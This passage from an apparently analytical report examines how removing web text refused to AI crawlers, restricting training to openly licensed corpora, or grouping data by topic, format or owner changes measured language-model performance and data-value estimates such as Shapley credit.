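| 10% | 10% lost | 0.001% lost | practically none lost |
| 50% | 50% lost | 3% lost | 0.0001% lost |
| 80% | 80% lost | 33% lost | 1% lost |
| 95% | 95% lost | 77% lost | 36% lost |

Widely reported facts stay in the training data until most of the web has refused crawlers, and then they disappear quickly. A model usually needs to see a fact several times to learn it, so in practice the losses would begin sooner. A developer therefore can't extrapolate linearly from the effect of removing 8% of the tokens to a web where most sites refuse. A fact that appears on only one site is lost when that site refuses, and general tests rarely cover such facts.

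But refusals aren't independent. If all the sites that carry a fact leave together, its chance of disappearing is $q$ again, however many copies there were. This could happen, for example, when one company owns many newspapers. *Reading the News* (2026) describes an archive of 21.7 million Swedish articles from Bonnier News, whose titles often run each other's stories. If one title left, the others would still have copies of the stories they shared, but if the whole company left, all those copies would go.

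Software can also make many sites leave the training data at once. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and traced who had written each refusal. Between August and September, the shop platform Shoptet had begun adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that refuses AI training unless the shop owner changes the setting. That template accounts for 78% of Czech refusals. Without it, the share of Czech sites that refuse would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Thousands of shops joined something like a data strike, most of them probably without their owners noticing. A model would lose little without these shops unless it needed to know about Czech retail, but a publishing platform could change its default just as easily.

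### How much of the web refuses

The share of the web that refuses AI crawlers depends on whether one counts sites or text, and on which sites one includes. Across the five countries, Lawenda found that 0.70% to 3.82% of sites refused AI training. Popular sites refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as sites too small to appear in a popularity ranking. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the world's million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Popular sites also tend to hold more text, which probably helps explain why Fan and colleagues lost 8% of their tokens even though so few ordinary sites refuse.

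Common Crawl's records understate how many sites refuse AI crawlers. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, Lawenda found refusals on 2.94% of the working sites that Common Crawl had recorded recently, and on 4.78% of those it had not. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, account for the difference. Any estimate of the data compliance gap that starts from Common Crawl also undercounts refusals.

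Website owners can also refuse AI crawlers in their terms of service, which Fan and colleagues did not consider. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that robots.txt restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4 and other large web datasets, while terms of service restricted nearly 45%. A developer who honoured both would remove far more text, so the small gap measured for robots.txt alone would not reliably predict the effect. *Consent in Crisis* also warns that refusals will leave models with older text and less text from news sites and forums, a change that a test on long-established facts would not detect.

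### Apertus

The same Swiss universities have applied the filter to much larger models. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that they trained on 15 trillion tokens with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers identified websites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from data collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

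Apertus shows that the permitted part of the web is large enough to train a model of this size. Its data compliance gap is unknown because the report describes no matching model trained on all sites. The gap could be larger than in the small experiment because the developers reused many datasets across training stages, so removing pages meant repeating the others more often. They also compared candidate datasets on 1.5-billion-parameter models without the filter, then rechecked most of the resulting mixtures with the filter at 3 billion parameters.

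They did run a with-and-without comparison on the fine-tuning data, removing examples with restrictive or unclear licences and examples from providers that refuse AI training. The comparison started from the 8-billion-parameter model after 10 trillion tokens of training. The published scores on 13 tests average 0.466 before the filter and 0.435 after it. The reported drop in the average is 5.8%, from 0.443 to 0.417, but those two figures are the scores on a single test of social bias.

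That drop comes entirely from two versions of MMLU, an exam-style test on many subjects. The average of the other 11 scores didn't fall. The score on the stricter version halved, from 0.513 to 0.253. Such a narrow loss suggests that the filter removed examples of how to answer this kind of question more than it removed knowledge. A developer could probably reverse the loss by writing new examples.

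In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training both models on trillions more tokens, adding images and sound. They again applied websites' refusals to old pages. The new 8-billion-parameter version leads fully open models of its size on tests of knowledge. This result is consistent with a small data compliance gap, but the competing models differ in many other ways.

How the filter treated sites with unknown rules mattered more for images than for text. The filter keeps a site unless the developers know that it refuses AI crawlers. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with pictures, this removes about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites in the developers' database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%, because they had never looked up the rules of most of the sites. Some other image collections record only the server that stores each picture, so the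 developers could not apply website owners' refusals to them.

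## Training only on openly licensed text

The developers of Apertus left out websites that had refused AI crawlers and kept the rest. A stricter developer would keep a text only if its owner has given everyone permission to reuse it, or if copyright doesn't apply. This rule would exclude most of the web, almost all newspapers and most books from the past hundred years.

### What the Common Pile contains

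Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They count a text as openly licensed if anyone may use, change and share it for any purpose. This definition includes text under Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and the same licence on adaptations, but excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. Public-domain text, such as US government documents and books published in the United States before 1929, also qualifies.

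People often repost others' work under a licence they have no right to grant, so Kandpal and colleagues used only sources where they trusted that the licence came from the copyright holder. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a mark may cover only one photo on a page. After filtering, 58 gigabytes of web text remained.

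Filtering reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, mainly by discarding poor code. Kandpal and colleagues sampled most of the better sources six times and used a quarter of the patents, the largest remaining source. Research papers made up about 34% of the final mixture, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 13%, code 13%, web pages 9% and news 0.04%. Based on the published sizes, the mixture's trillion tokens came from about 320 billion distinct ones.

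### Changing only the corpus

Projects like this offer two kinds of comparison. In a controlled run, the experimenter changes only the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The last column of the table averages the seven published scores. (The paper's own averages are 1 to 2 points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test.)

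| Training text | ARC (science) | MMLU (exams) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (practical tasks) | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile mixture | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| Common Corpus (also open) | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web) | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb (well-filtered web) | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

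The Common Pile model trailed the FineWeb model by about 3 points. Three tests of common sense account for roughly 90% of that gap, and the two models did equally well on science and exam questions. Kandpal and colleagues point to earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend on personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Scientists, by contrast, often have to publish under open licences.

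Licensing accounts for only part of the gap. OSCAR and FineWeb both consist of unlicensed web text, yet they also differ by 3 points, so filtering can make as much difference as licensing.

The experiment also differs from a true removal. A developer free to use everything would train on openly licensed and unlicensed text together, so a true removal would measure how much worse the model gets without the unlicensed part. These runs instead compare models trained on one corpus with models trained on another. If a good mixture of both beats either alone, the real loss is larger than 3 points.

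*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a true removal, though only in fine-tuning. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on all 2,657 training articles, then on only the 1,431 with permissive licences. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 2.1. The removed articles were not replaced, so the loss may come from having fewer articles. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on 1,431 articles chosen at random from the full set would show whether the licences mattered.

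### Comparing finished models

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two full models with 7 billion parameters, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. They compared each with older models of the same size and training length. The table separates the two programming tests from the other nine.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Mean of nine general tests | Mean of two programming tests |
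|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 59.9 | 23.9 |
| MPT | 1 | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 62.1 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 | 62.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 69.1 | 81.0 |

Over all eleven tests, Comma v0.1-1T averaged 54.7 and Llama 1 averaged 53.4. The whole lead comes from programming. The Comma models are good at it, but that doesn't justify leaving out unlicensed text, because any developer can add the same open-source code. On the other tests, Comma had the same weaknesses as in the small experiment. It scored 62.6 on HellaSwag, against 76.2 for Llama 1, and 70.8 on PIQA, against 77.2. It did better than Llama 1 on MMLU, 42.4 to 34.8.

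Finished models also differ in tokenizer, training settings and data mixture, and Kandpal and colleagues could use filtering methods that didn't exist when Meta trained Llama 1. The comparison is therefore evidence that a team with only openly licensed text could build a useful 7-billion-parameter model in 2025, about as good as those from 2023. It doesn't measure how much better the model would have been with unlicensed text added.

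### Does the gap grow with model size?

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on nine different corpora, at four sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens from a single corpus, with the same settings. The model trained on Common Corpus did worst at every size. The one trained on the Common Pile mixture did better, but not as well as those trained on the best-filtered web corpora. The gaps between corpora widened as the models grew.

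Some widening of the gap is expected as models grow, because very small models are close to guessing on many tests whatever text they were trained on. It is reasonable to expect the gap to persist in much larger models, but these runs don't show how big it would be.

The results were different for one permissively licensed corpus, MixtureVitae, which ranked near the bottom at 130 million parameters but close to FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance. But MixtureVitae contains a lot of text written by other language models, so training on it is a less clean test of removing text that isn't openly licensed.

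### Norwegian books and newspapers

FineWeb consists of web pages, so comparisons with it reveal little about what commercial publishers' books and newspapers contribute. The National Library of Norway measured this directly in *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025), which aimed to quantify what copyrighted works contribute to model quality. In late 2023, organisations representing Norway's publishers had asked the government for compensation if developers trained language models on their works. The Ministry of Culture and Equality then asked the library for evidence to inform a possible payment scheme. The library has digitised almost every Norwegian book, and the rights-holders agreed to the research.

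The experiments appear in de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model on a base dataset of 40 billion words, which excluded publisher-controlled books and newspapers, and another on an extended dataset of 82 billion words, which included them. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so leaving out these works was a same-budget removal. Training went through the base dataset about three times and the extended dataset about twice.

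To measure types of text separately, the researchers trained the finished base model for 10,000 more steps on one type at a time. The score adds up results on nine skills, including translation, summarising and world knowledge.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Full extended dataset, from scratch | 82.1 | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
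| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 13.4 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

In the totals published by De la Rosa and colleagues, fiction and translated books both lowered the score, although they describe fiction as the only type that did. Many of the translated books are probably novels.

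Besides protected works, the researchers added web text, code and foreign-language text to the extended dataset to keep the balance of languages. These additions made up about a third of the extra words, so protected works don't account for all of the 6.7%.

The figures for separate types have a bigger problem. The researchers didn't train the base model for 10,000 more steps on its own data, so the gains include any improvement from longer training alone. Each of these models also ended its training on a single type of text. A model that has just trained only on novels may have got worse at summarising news for that reason alone, and mixing the novels with other text might have prevented this. The fiction set was also small, so this stage probably went through it about four times, compared with about twice for newspapers.

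The effects also varied widely between skills, which the totals don't show. Newspapers raised the scores for Norwegian language and translation by a combined 31 points, while the scores for the other seven skills fell by a net total of about 5 points. The language score includes tests of comma placement and grammar, where professionally edited text should help. Fiction raised the scores for four of the nine skills, including the variety and readability of the model's writing. None of the tests involved writing a story, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new ones that do. Their result for fiction doesn't necessarily conflict with Meta's reported gain from LibGen novels, which was measured on an English reading test.

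The protected works mattered much less when training began from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. The extended dataset then improved the total by only 0.6%. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral had already learned from so much text that more of it added little, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar works, in which case the comparison never removed them.

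This makes it awkward to base payments on the results. A scheme that followed the table would pay newspapers well and novelists nothing, and a developer who started from Mistral would owe almost nobody. De la Rosa and colleagues argue more modestly that the improvements justify some compensation, and that the evidence can help policymakers design it.

The results led some rights-holders to demand a new reading of the agreements that had allowed their newspapers into the base dataset, so the researchers couldn't release the base models as planned. They removed about a billion words of newspapers, trained new models and released those instead. The new models performed on par with the old ones, so removing the newspapers made no clear difference when the rest of the data stayed in place.

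### Newer models and looser rules

Common Corpus, which did poorly in the controlled runs, covers many more languages than the Common Pile. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including many old books and periodicals. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. On two tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing gets 50%, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored about 59% on both. A model can seemingly learn grammar well enough from old books, but this one was weak in common sense, as Comma was.

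Other groups have extended the open collections to particular languages. Danish Foundation Models made *DFM-Decoder-open-v0-7b-pt* by training Comma v0.1-2T on another 30 billion tokens of openly licensed Danish and English text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

The most impressive scores come from Mimir, another Danish Foundation Models project, which is unrelated to the Norwegian project of the same name. The first version of its paper, *DFM Mimir v1* (2026), presented a model as trained only on "permissible" data. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mimir* that the updated version, with 1.78 billion parameters, averaged 77.8 on seven English tests, compared with 77.1 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a much larger model. On mathematics and programming, Mimir scored 71.1 and Qwen 85.8. In Lundgreen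 (2026), *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*, Schneider-Kamp calls Mimir the best model in the world for its size.

"Permissible" is a looser standard than "openly licensed" because it also covers text used by agreement and text that research institutions may use under the European Union's exception for text and data mining. Mimir also has an unusual architecture that applies the same layers several times, and it trained on questions and tasks with answers instead of ordinary web pages. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues didn't test how much each of these contributed.

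The training tasks may also have included practice for the tests. Part of Mimir's data comes from Flan, a collection that includes WinoGrande and DROP, and Mimir beat every other model in the comparison on both tests. Kandpal and colleagues left WinoGrande out of their small experiment because their own data included it. Mimir's scores are good evidence that a small team can build a capable model under these rules, but they don't measure the effect of leaving out unlicensed text.

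### Unlicensed text at one remove

Mimir's developers used Google's Gemma 4 31B to write new training examples, repair flawed ones and translate others into Danish. When an existing dataset didn't meet their rules, they sometimes had Gemma write a replacement for the same task. This kept the original wording out of Mimir's training data but added the output of a commercial model that had presumably learned from a lot of unlicensed text.

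Let $O$ be the openly licensed text, $U$ the unlicensed text, and $S(X)$ text written by a model that trained on $X$. If $f$ is a test score, removing $U$ completely would change it by

$$f\big(O+S(O)\big)-f\big(O+U\big),$$

whereas a project that uses an ordinary commercial model as its writer can at most measure

$$f\big(O+S(O+U)\big)-f\big(O+U\big).$$

The synthetic text acts as a substitute for $U$. If the model that wrote it learned useful things from unlicensed sources and the text passes them on, the measured loss will be too small. A developer could measure the effect of removing $U$ completely by using Comma to write the synthetic examples, but none of these projects did so.

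*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic text only if a permissively licensed model wrote it from permissively licensed or public-domain material. But a model's licence governs what people may do with the model, and doesn't guarantee that the model's training text was openly licensed.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers don't need indiscriminate web scraping to train capable models. This is less convincing because, at 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on MixtureVitae nearly matched the FineWeb-Edu model's average only because of two tests. It scored 39% against 26% on MMLU, and 49% against 21% on CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model averaged 64% and the MixtureVitae model averaged 59%.

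Synthetic text could help on those two tests by passing on knowledge or by showing the model many questions and answers. Nezhurina and colleagues favour the second explanation for MMLU, because the only other corpus to do well on it also contained a lot of instruction-like or reasoning text. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, MixtureVitae only matched the Common Pile mixture on HellaSwag and PIQA, and both trailed the web corpora. So the synthetic text did little to supply the everyday common sense that openly licensed text lacks.

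Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by language models because it isn't clear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. This makes Comma the cleaner experiment, although they did transcribe videos with a speech-recognition model. Common Corpus is less clear-cut because its makers corrected scanning errors with a model based on Meta's Llama 3 8B. That model sometimes rewrites badly damaged passages, so a page from an old newspaper may include sentences the model composed.

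Schneider-Kamp and colleagues checked whether Mimir reproduces its training text and found long exact matches for at most 0.015% of documents. This is reassuring about direct copying, but the audits compared Mimir's output with its own training documents, so they couldn't detect anything that Gemma had learned from a copyrighted book and passed on in different words.

### Is open text enough?

Kandpal and colleagues argue that openly licensed text is enough to train competitive models, and their comparison with Llama 1 and 2 supports this for models of that generation. Those models are now out of date, though. Qwen3 8B, released in 2025, scored 77.0 on MMLU, while their Comma v0.1-1T scored 42.4. They respond that Qwen3 was trained on 36 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that its data were better.

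They are right about data quality, but a developer restricted to open text can't easily match Qwen3's training length. Reaching 36 trillion tokens would take more than 100 passes over Comma's distinct text, or about 18 over all of Common Corpus. Comma v0.1-2T already passed over some sources 16 times, which Kandpal and colleagues consider excessive. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus alone is large enough only for small models. For such a developer, the shortage of text is part of the restriction's effect, as it is when removing a source also shrinks the training budget.

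The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile, or 3.8 terabytes, dates from 2020 or later. At that rate, though, text of this kind would take well over a century to reach 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 144 terabytes. Better filtering, longer-lasting benefits from repetition, or synthetic text from openly trained models could reduce how much text a developer needs. Until someone trains a large model only on openly licensed text, the results for small models are weak evidence of how much performance a leading model would lose.

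## How the choice of groups changes the answer

Licence is only one way to divide a corpus. The same web page also belongs to a website, a topic and a format, and a clustering program may group it with pages of similar content. Each division means removing different parts of the corpus, and the results can differ on which data matter.

### Topics, formats and clusters

Most recent training data come from Common Crawl, whose pages have little structure beyond their web addresses. There are far too many websites to test one by one. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted over 14 million websites in a sample of 200 billion tokens, nearly all with fewer than 1,000 pages. They therefore built WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article.

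Wettig and colleagues drafted the categories from existing web directories, had a large language model sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading its answers. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. They then trained small classifiers to reproduce the large model's labels and used them to label the whole corpus. The categories therefore depend on human judgement and on what a model can recognise, and Wettig and colleagues say there are many other valid ways to divide the web.

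The same study also tried automatic clustering, which groups pages by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). The clusters' overlap with the topics was 0.46 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), but their overlap with the formats was only 0.13. An analyst who relied on clustering would mostly measure the effects of topic and could easily miss an effect of format.

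Next, they ran mixture regression separately on the topics, the formats and 24 clusters. For each grouping, they trained 512 proxy models, searched for the mixture that would do best on the tests MMLU and HellaSwag, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens of that mixture. For the last row of the table, they multiplied the recommended topic shares by the recommended format shares.

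| Groups reweighted | MMLU (exams) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Easy (school science) | SocialIQA (social situations) | Mean of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| Topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 53.7 |
| Formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 47.4 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats | 32.7 | 60.1 | 69.7 | 49.3 | 54.6 |

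The averages for clusters, topics and formats differ by at most 0.5 points, which could easily be seed noise, so the experiment doesn't show which division is best. But the choice of division matters on individual tests. Reweighting formats raised the HellaSwag score by 3.4 points, while reweighting topics lowered it by 1.3, even though HellaSwag was one of the two targets. An analyst who had only the topic labels might conclude that the corpus was already well balanced for HellaSwag.

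Part of the benefit of a quality filter can come from changing the mix of groups. A filter called FineWeb-Edu, which rates the educational value of each page, raised the mean score to 54.2. Wettig and colleagues then picked random pages in the same topic and format proportions as the filtered data. These raised the score to 53.8, which was 84% of the filter's gain. The same test with another filter reproduced only 35% of its gain. Both filters gained about 3 points, so these percentages are rough. FineWeb-Edu seems to have helped largely by choosing more pages about subjects like science, health and history, while the other filter seems to have depended more on which pages it chose within each group.

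### Topics against sources

*Topic Over Source* (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, compared two ways of dividing SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. The first used the corpus's seven sources, such as C4, Wikipedia and GitHub. The second used 12 topics, which a language model formed by merging clusters of documents. The researchers applied the same two mixing methods to both divisions and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each.

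| Mixing method | By source | By topic |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| RegMix | 43.9 | 44.4 |

Random sampling without either method scored 43.5 on the same nine tests. Peng and colleagues explain the advantage of topics by noting that a source like C4 contains both useful science pages and less useful entertainment, so raising its share raises both. This explanation is plausible, but leads of 0.9 and 0.5 points are weak evidence for it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the advantage of grouping by topic, because twelve groups allow finer control than seven.

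The topic labels were rough too. When Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o which topics suited a document, its first choice matched the clustering only 57% of the time, so deleting the "science" group would probably leave many science documents in the corpus.

### A map of 576 groups

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) crossed WebOrganizer's topics with its formats to get 576 groups, such as health tutorials or political news articles. They wanted to know which groups support social reasoning in Olmo 3 7B and which support scientific reasoning. They measured social reasoning with SocialIQA and scientific reasoning with ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They also used two sections of MMLU to test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and engineering (STEM).

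Matlin and colleagues built the map by scoring documents instead of removing them. They compressed each document's gradient, adjusted it for curvature and scaled it to length 1. They then measured how well it lined up with the average gradient for a test's correct answers. A positive score means that training on the document should push the model towards those answers.

They averaged the scores over up to 10,000 documents per group, 5.7 million in total, and then standardised the 576 averages for each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative score therefore strictly means only that a group is below average, but the group's documents probably also hurt performance on that test, since the scores were centred near zero before standardisation. The whole study took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

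SocialIQA scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with scores on the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Technical documentation was the most helpful format for those three tests, while customer support was the most helpful for SocialIQA. Wettig and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the topic and format mixtures each raised the average score but lowered the SocialIQA score by more than 2 points.

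The group of customer-support pages about literature had by far the highest score for SocialIQA, 16.0. These pages are mostly short questions and answers for book clubs. The same group scored between −1.9 and −7.3 on the other tests. It contains about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens, or roughly five in every million tokens that Matlin and colleagues classified.

This tiny group has a surprisingly large effect on the study's conclusions. Literature was the topic that most favoured SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge, with a gap of 0.91 between its two scores. But a topic's score is the plain average of its 24 formats, so the book-club group alone supplies

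$$\frac{16.0-(-1.9)}{24}\approx 0.75$$

of that gap. Literature's creative writing, with 47 billion tokens, has the same weight in the average as the book-club pages. If each format counted in proportion to its tokens, the book-club pages would contribute almost nothing. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) sensibly warns against treating the results as a recipe for adding literature.

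The low correlations also depend partly on this group. The correlation between two sets of standardised scores is the average of their products, and this one group accounts for $16^2/576$, or 44%, of the variation in SocialIQA's scores. Without it, the three correlations would rise to about 0.35, and SocialIQA would still stand out, but less.

### What unlearning confirmed

Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to check the scores by topic rather than for the 576 groups. For each topic and test, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores for that test. As a control, they separately made it unlearn random documents from the same topic. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the high-scoring documents than the random ones, across 24 topics and three seeds.

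| Test | Median extra loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

This is good evidence that the scores identify relevant documents for SocialIQA, but there is little or no such evidence for the other tests. The size of the random sets is unclear. The first version of the paper describes them as equal in size to the high-scoring sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, gives their size as 1,000 documents. If the data page is right, the SocialIQA result is probably stronger, because forgetting five times as many random documents still did less damage.

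The evidence that topics matter is weaker. In another set of runs, the model unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, with a random sample from the whole corpus as the control. On all four tests, unlearning the random sample did at least roughly as much damage as unlearning a typical topic. Most of the damage may therefore have come from the unlearning procedure itself.

Matlin and colleagues also tested whether choosing documents within a topic makes unlearning more selective. They measured selectivity by dividing the damage to SocialIQA by the average damage to the other tests. The ratio was 8.6 for the highest-scoring literature documents, 11.6 for random literature documents, and 14.4 for the highest-scoring documents from any topic. So restricting the choice to literature made the damage less specific to social reasoning. Other comparisons in the paper favoured choosing within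 a topic for SocialIQA, and they call the overall evidence mixed.

Nobody has unlearned the book-club group on its own. In the runs with 2,000 documents, Matlin and colleagues used only documents of at least 512 tokens. This probably excluded most of the book-club group, whose documents average 245 words.

They later repeated the study on two models trained on other corpora, Comma v0.1-2T and DCLM-Baseline-7B. Unlearning was again selective, but the map of influential groups changed. One likely reason is that the same category name can cover very different text in another corpus. The openly licensed text that Kandpal and colleagues used for Comma contains little everyday web writing, for example. A group's influence also depends on what other data the model can learn from. A developer therefore can't reuse the map made from Olmo 3's data for a different corpus, even with the same 576 categories.

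### Four ways a partition decides the result

Sources that can substitute for each other seem to contribute nothing when they are in different groups, like the two news agencies in the earlier example. If five cookery websites teach the same techniques, the model loses nothing when any one of them is removed, but it loses everything they taught when cookery is removed as a topic.

A broad group can hide members with opposite effects. For example, a web source might have science pages that raise a score by 3 points and entertainment pages that lower it by 2 because they use up training time. Removing the whole source would lower the score by 1 point, which suggests keeping it. Measuring each topic separately would show that removing only the entertainment pages raises the score by 2 points. The measurement for the whole source is correct, but it doesn't reveal this better option.

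When a group is removed, copies of its text in other groups stay in the training data, as happened with republished news. Suppose a poet publishes a poem on her own website without an open licence, and a fan reposts it under an open licence that he had no right to grant. A model trained on both copies recites the poem correctly 90% of the time, and a model trained on only one does so 80% of the time. Removing everything without an open licence leaves the fan's copy in and lowers accuracy by 10 points, so the poet's page seems to contribute little. If the analyst grouped pages by shared text instead, both copies would be removed together and accuracy might fall to nearly zero.

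A group can seem valuable just because it is large. If a group of 10 billion tokens adds 2 points and a group of 100 million adds 0.5, the larger group matters more to a developer deciding which one to drop. But the smaller group adds 25 times as much per token, so it may be a better guide to what kind of text to collect next.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with the map of Olmo 3's data, because it shows the average influence of a document, not the total influence of a group. The same corpus contains 44.4 million academic documents about science and technology. Even if each book-club page helped 16 times as much as each academic document, the academic documents would contribute about 80 times as much in total, assuming the effects are additive.

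### When contributors split or merge

Once payments depend on these measurements, contributors will care how an analyst groups their data. Suppose a model trains on three equal blocks of similar text. The first block added raises the model's score by $d_1$, the second by $d_2$ and the third by $d_3$, regardless of the order in which the blocks are added. Publisher X owns two blocks and publisher Y owns one.

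If X counts as one contributor, removing it lowers the score by $d_2+d_3$ points. If X registers its blocks under two names, removing either one lowers the score by only $d_3$, so the two effects add up to $2d_3$. When each extra block adds less than the one before, splitting makes X look less valuable.

The Shapley value behaves differently. As one contributor, X comes before Y in half the orders and adds $d_1+d_2$. In the other half it comes second and adds $d_2+d_3$. With $D=d_1+d_2+d_3$ for the total gain, the average is

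$$\tfrac12(d_1+d_2)+\tfrac12(d_2+d_3)=\tfrac12(D+d_2).$$

If X splits, three identical contributors get $D/3$ each, and X collects $2D/3$. X therefore gains by splitting whenever $d_2$ is less than $D/3$, that is, whenever the second block adds less than the average block.

| Gain from first, second and third block | Removing X whole | Removing X's halves separately, added up | Shapley value, X as one | Shapley value, X as two |
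|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 5 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

In the first row, any one block is enough. X takes 1.7 points of credit from Y by splitting, although the training data and the model are unchanged. If X registered ten copies of the same text, it would get 10/11 of the credit. In the last row, the blocks are useful only together, so the losses from removing each of X's halves separately add up to twice the total gain.

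Reading the table in the other direction shows the effect of mergers. If two owners of one block each merged, they would lose Shapley credit in every row except the third, where they would gain. If all three blocks came under one owner, both measures would give that owner the full 10 points. In the second row, for instance, removing X alone loses 4 points and removing Y alone loses 1, but removing the merged company loses 10.

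A leave-group-out effect doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the rest of the corpus, so the effect of removing Y is $d_3$ however X registers its blocks. Y's Shapley value changes with that division, falling from 5 to 3.3 in the first row when X splits. Group influence is additive, so it doesn't reward splitting either, but it omits the interactions between blocks that cause all the differences in the table.

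One defence is to calculate Shapley values for owners, then divide each owner's share among its websites. This requires knowing who owns each website, and a publisher that profits from splitting itself into several websites has a reason to hide that it owns them.

### Choosing the groups

The right groups usually depend on the decision that the result will inform. For a licence negotiation, the group should be everything the publisher can withhold, which may be a whole catalogue. To choose a data mixture, each group should be something the developer can sample more or less often, such as a topic. To test whether a model could do without hazardous knowledge, an analyst needs to group documents by content, regardless of where they were published.

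When one person asks a developer to delete their work, even a single dataset is far too large a group to remove. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes software that tracks each contributor's records as a dataset is processed. On about 220,000 Wikipedia pages, deleting whole datasets would have removed 101 times as much as necessary. Tracking individual records reduced this to 1.3 times.

The analyst should fix the groups before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to choose a division that supports a favoured conclusion. Dividing the data into many groups also produces false positives. Testing 576 groups at the 5% level would flag about 29 even if none had an effect, so Matlin and colleagues corrected their tests for the number of groups.

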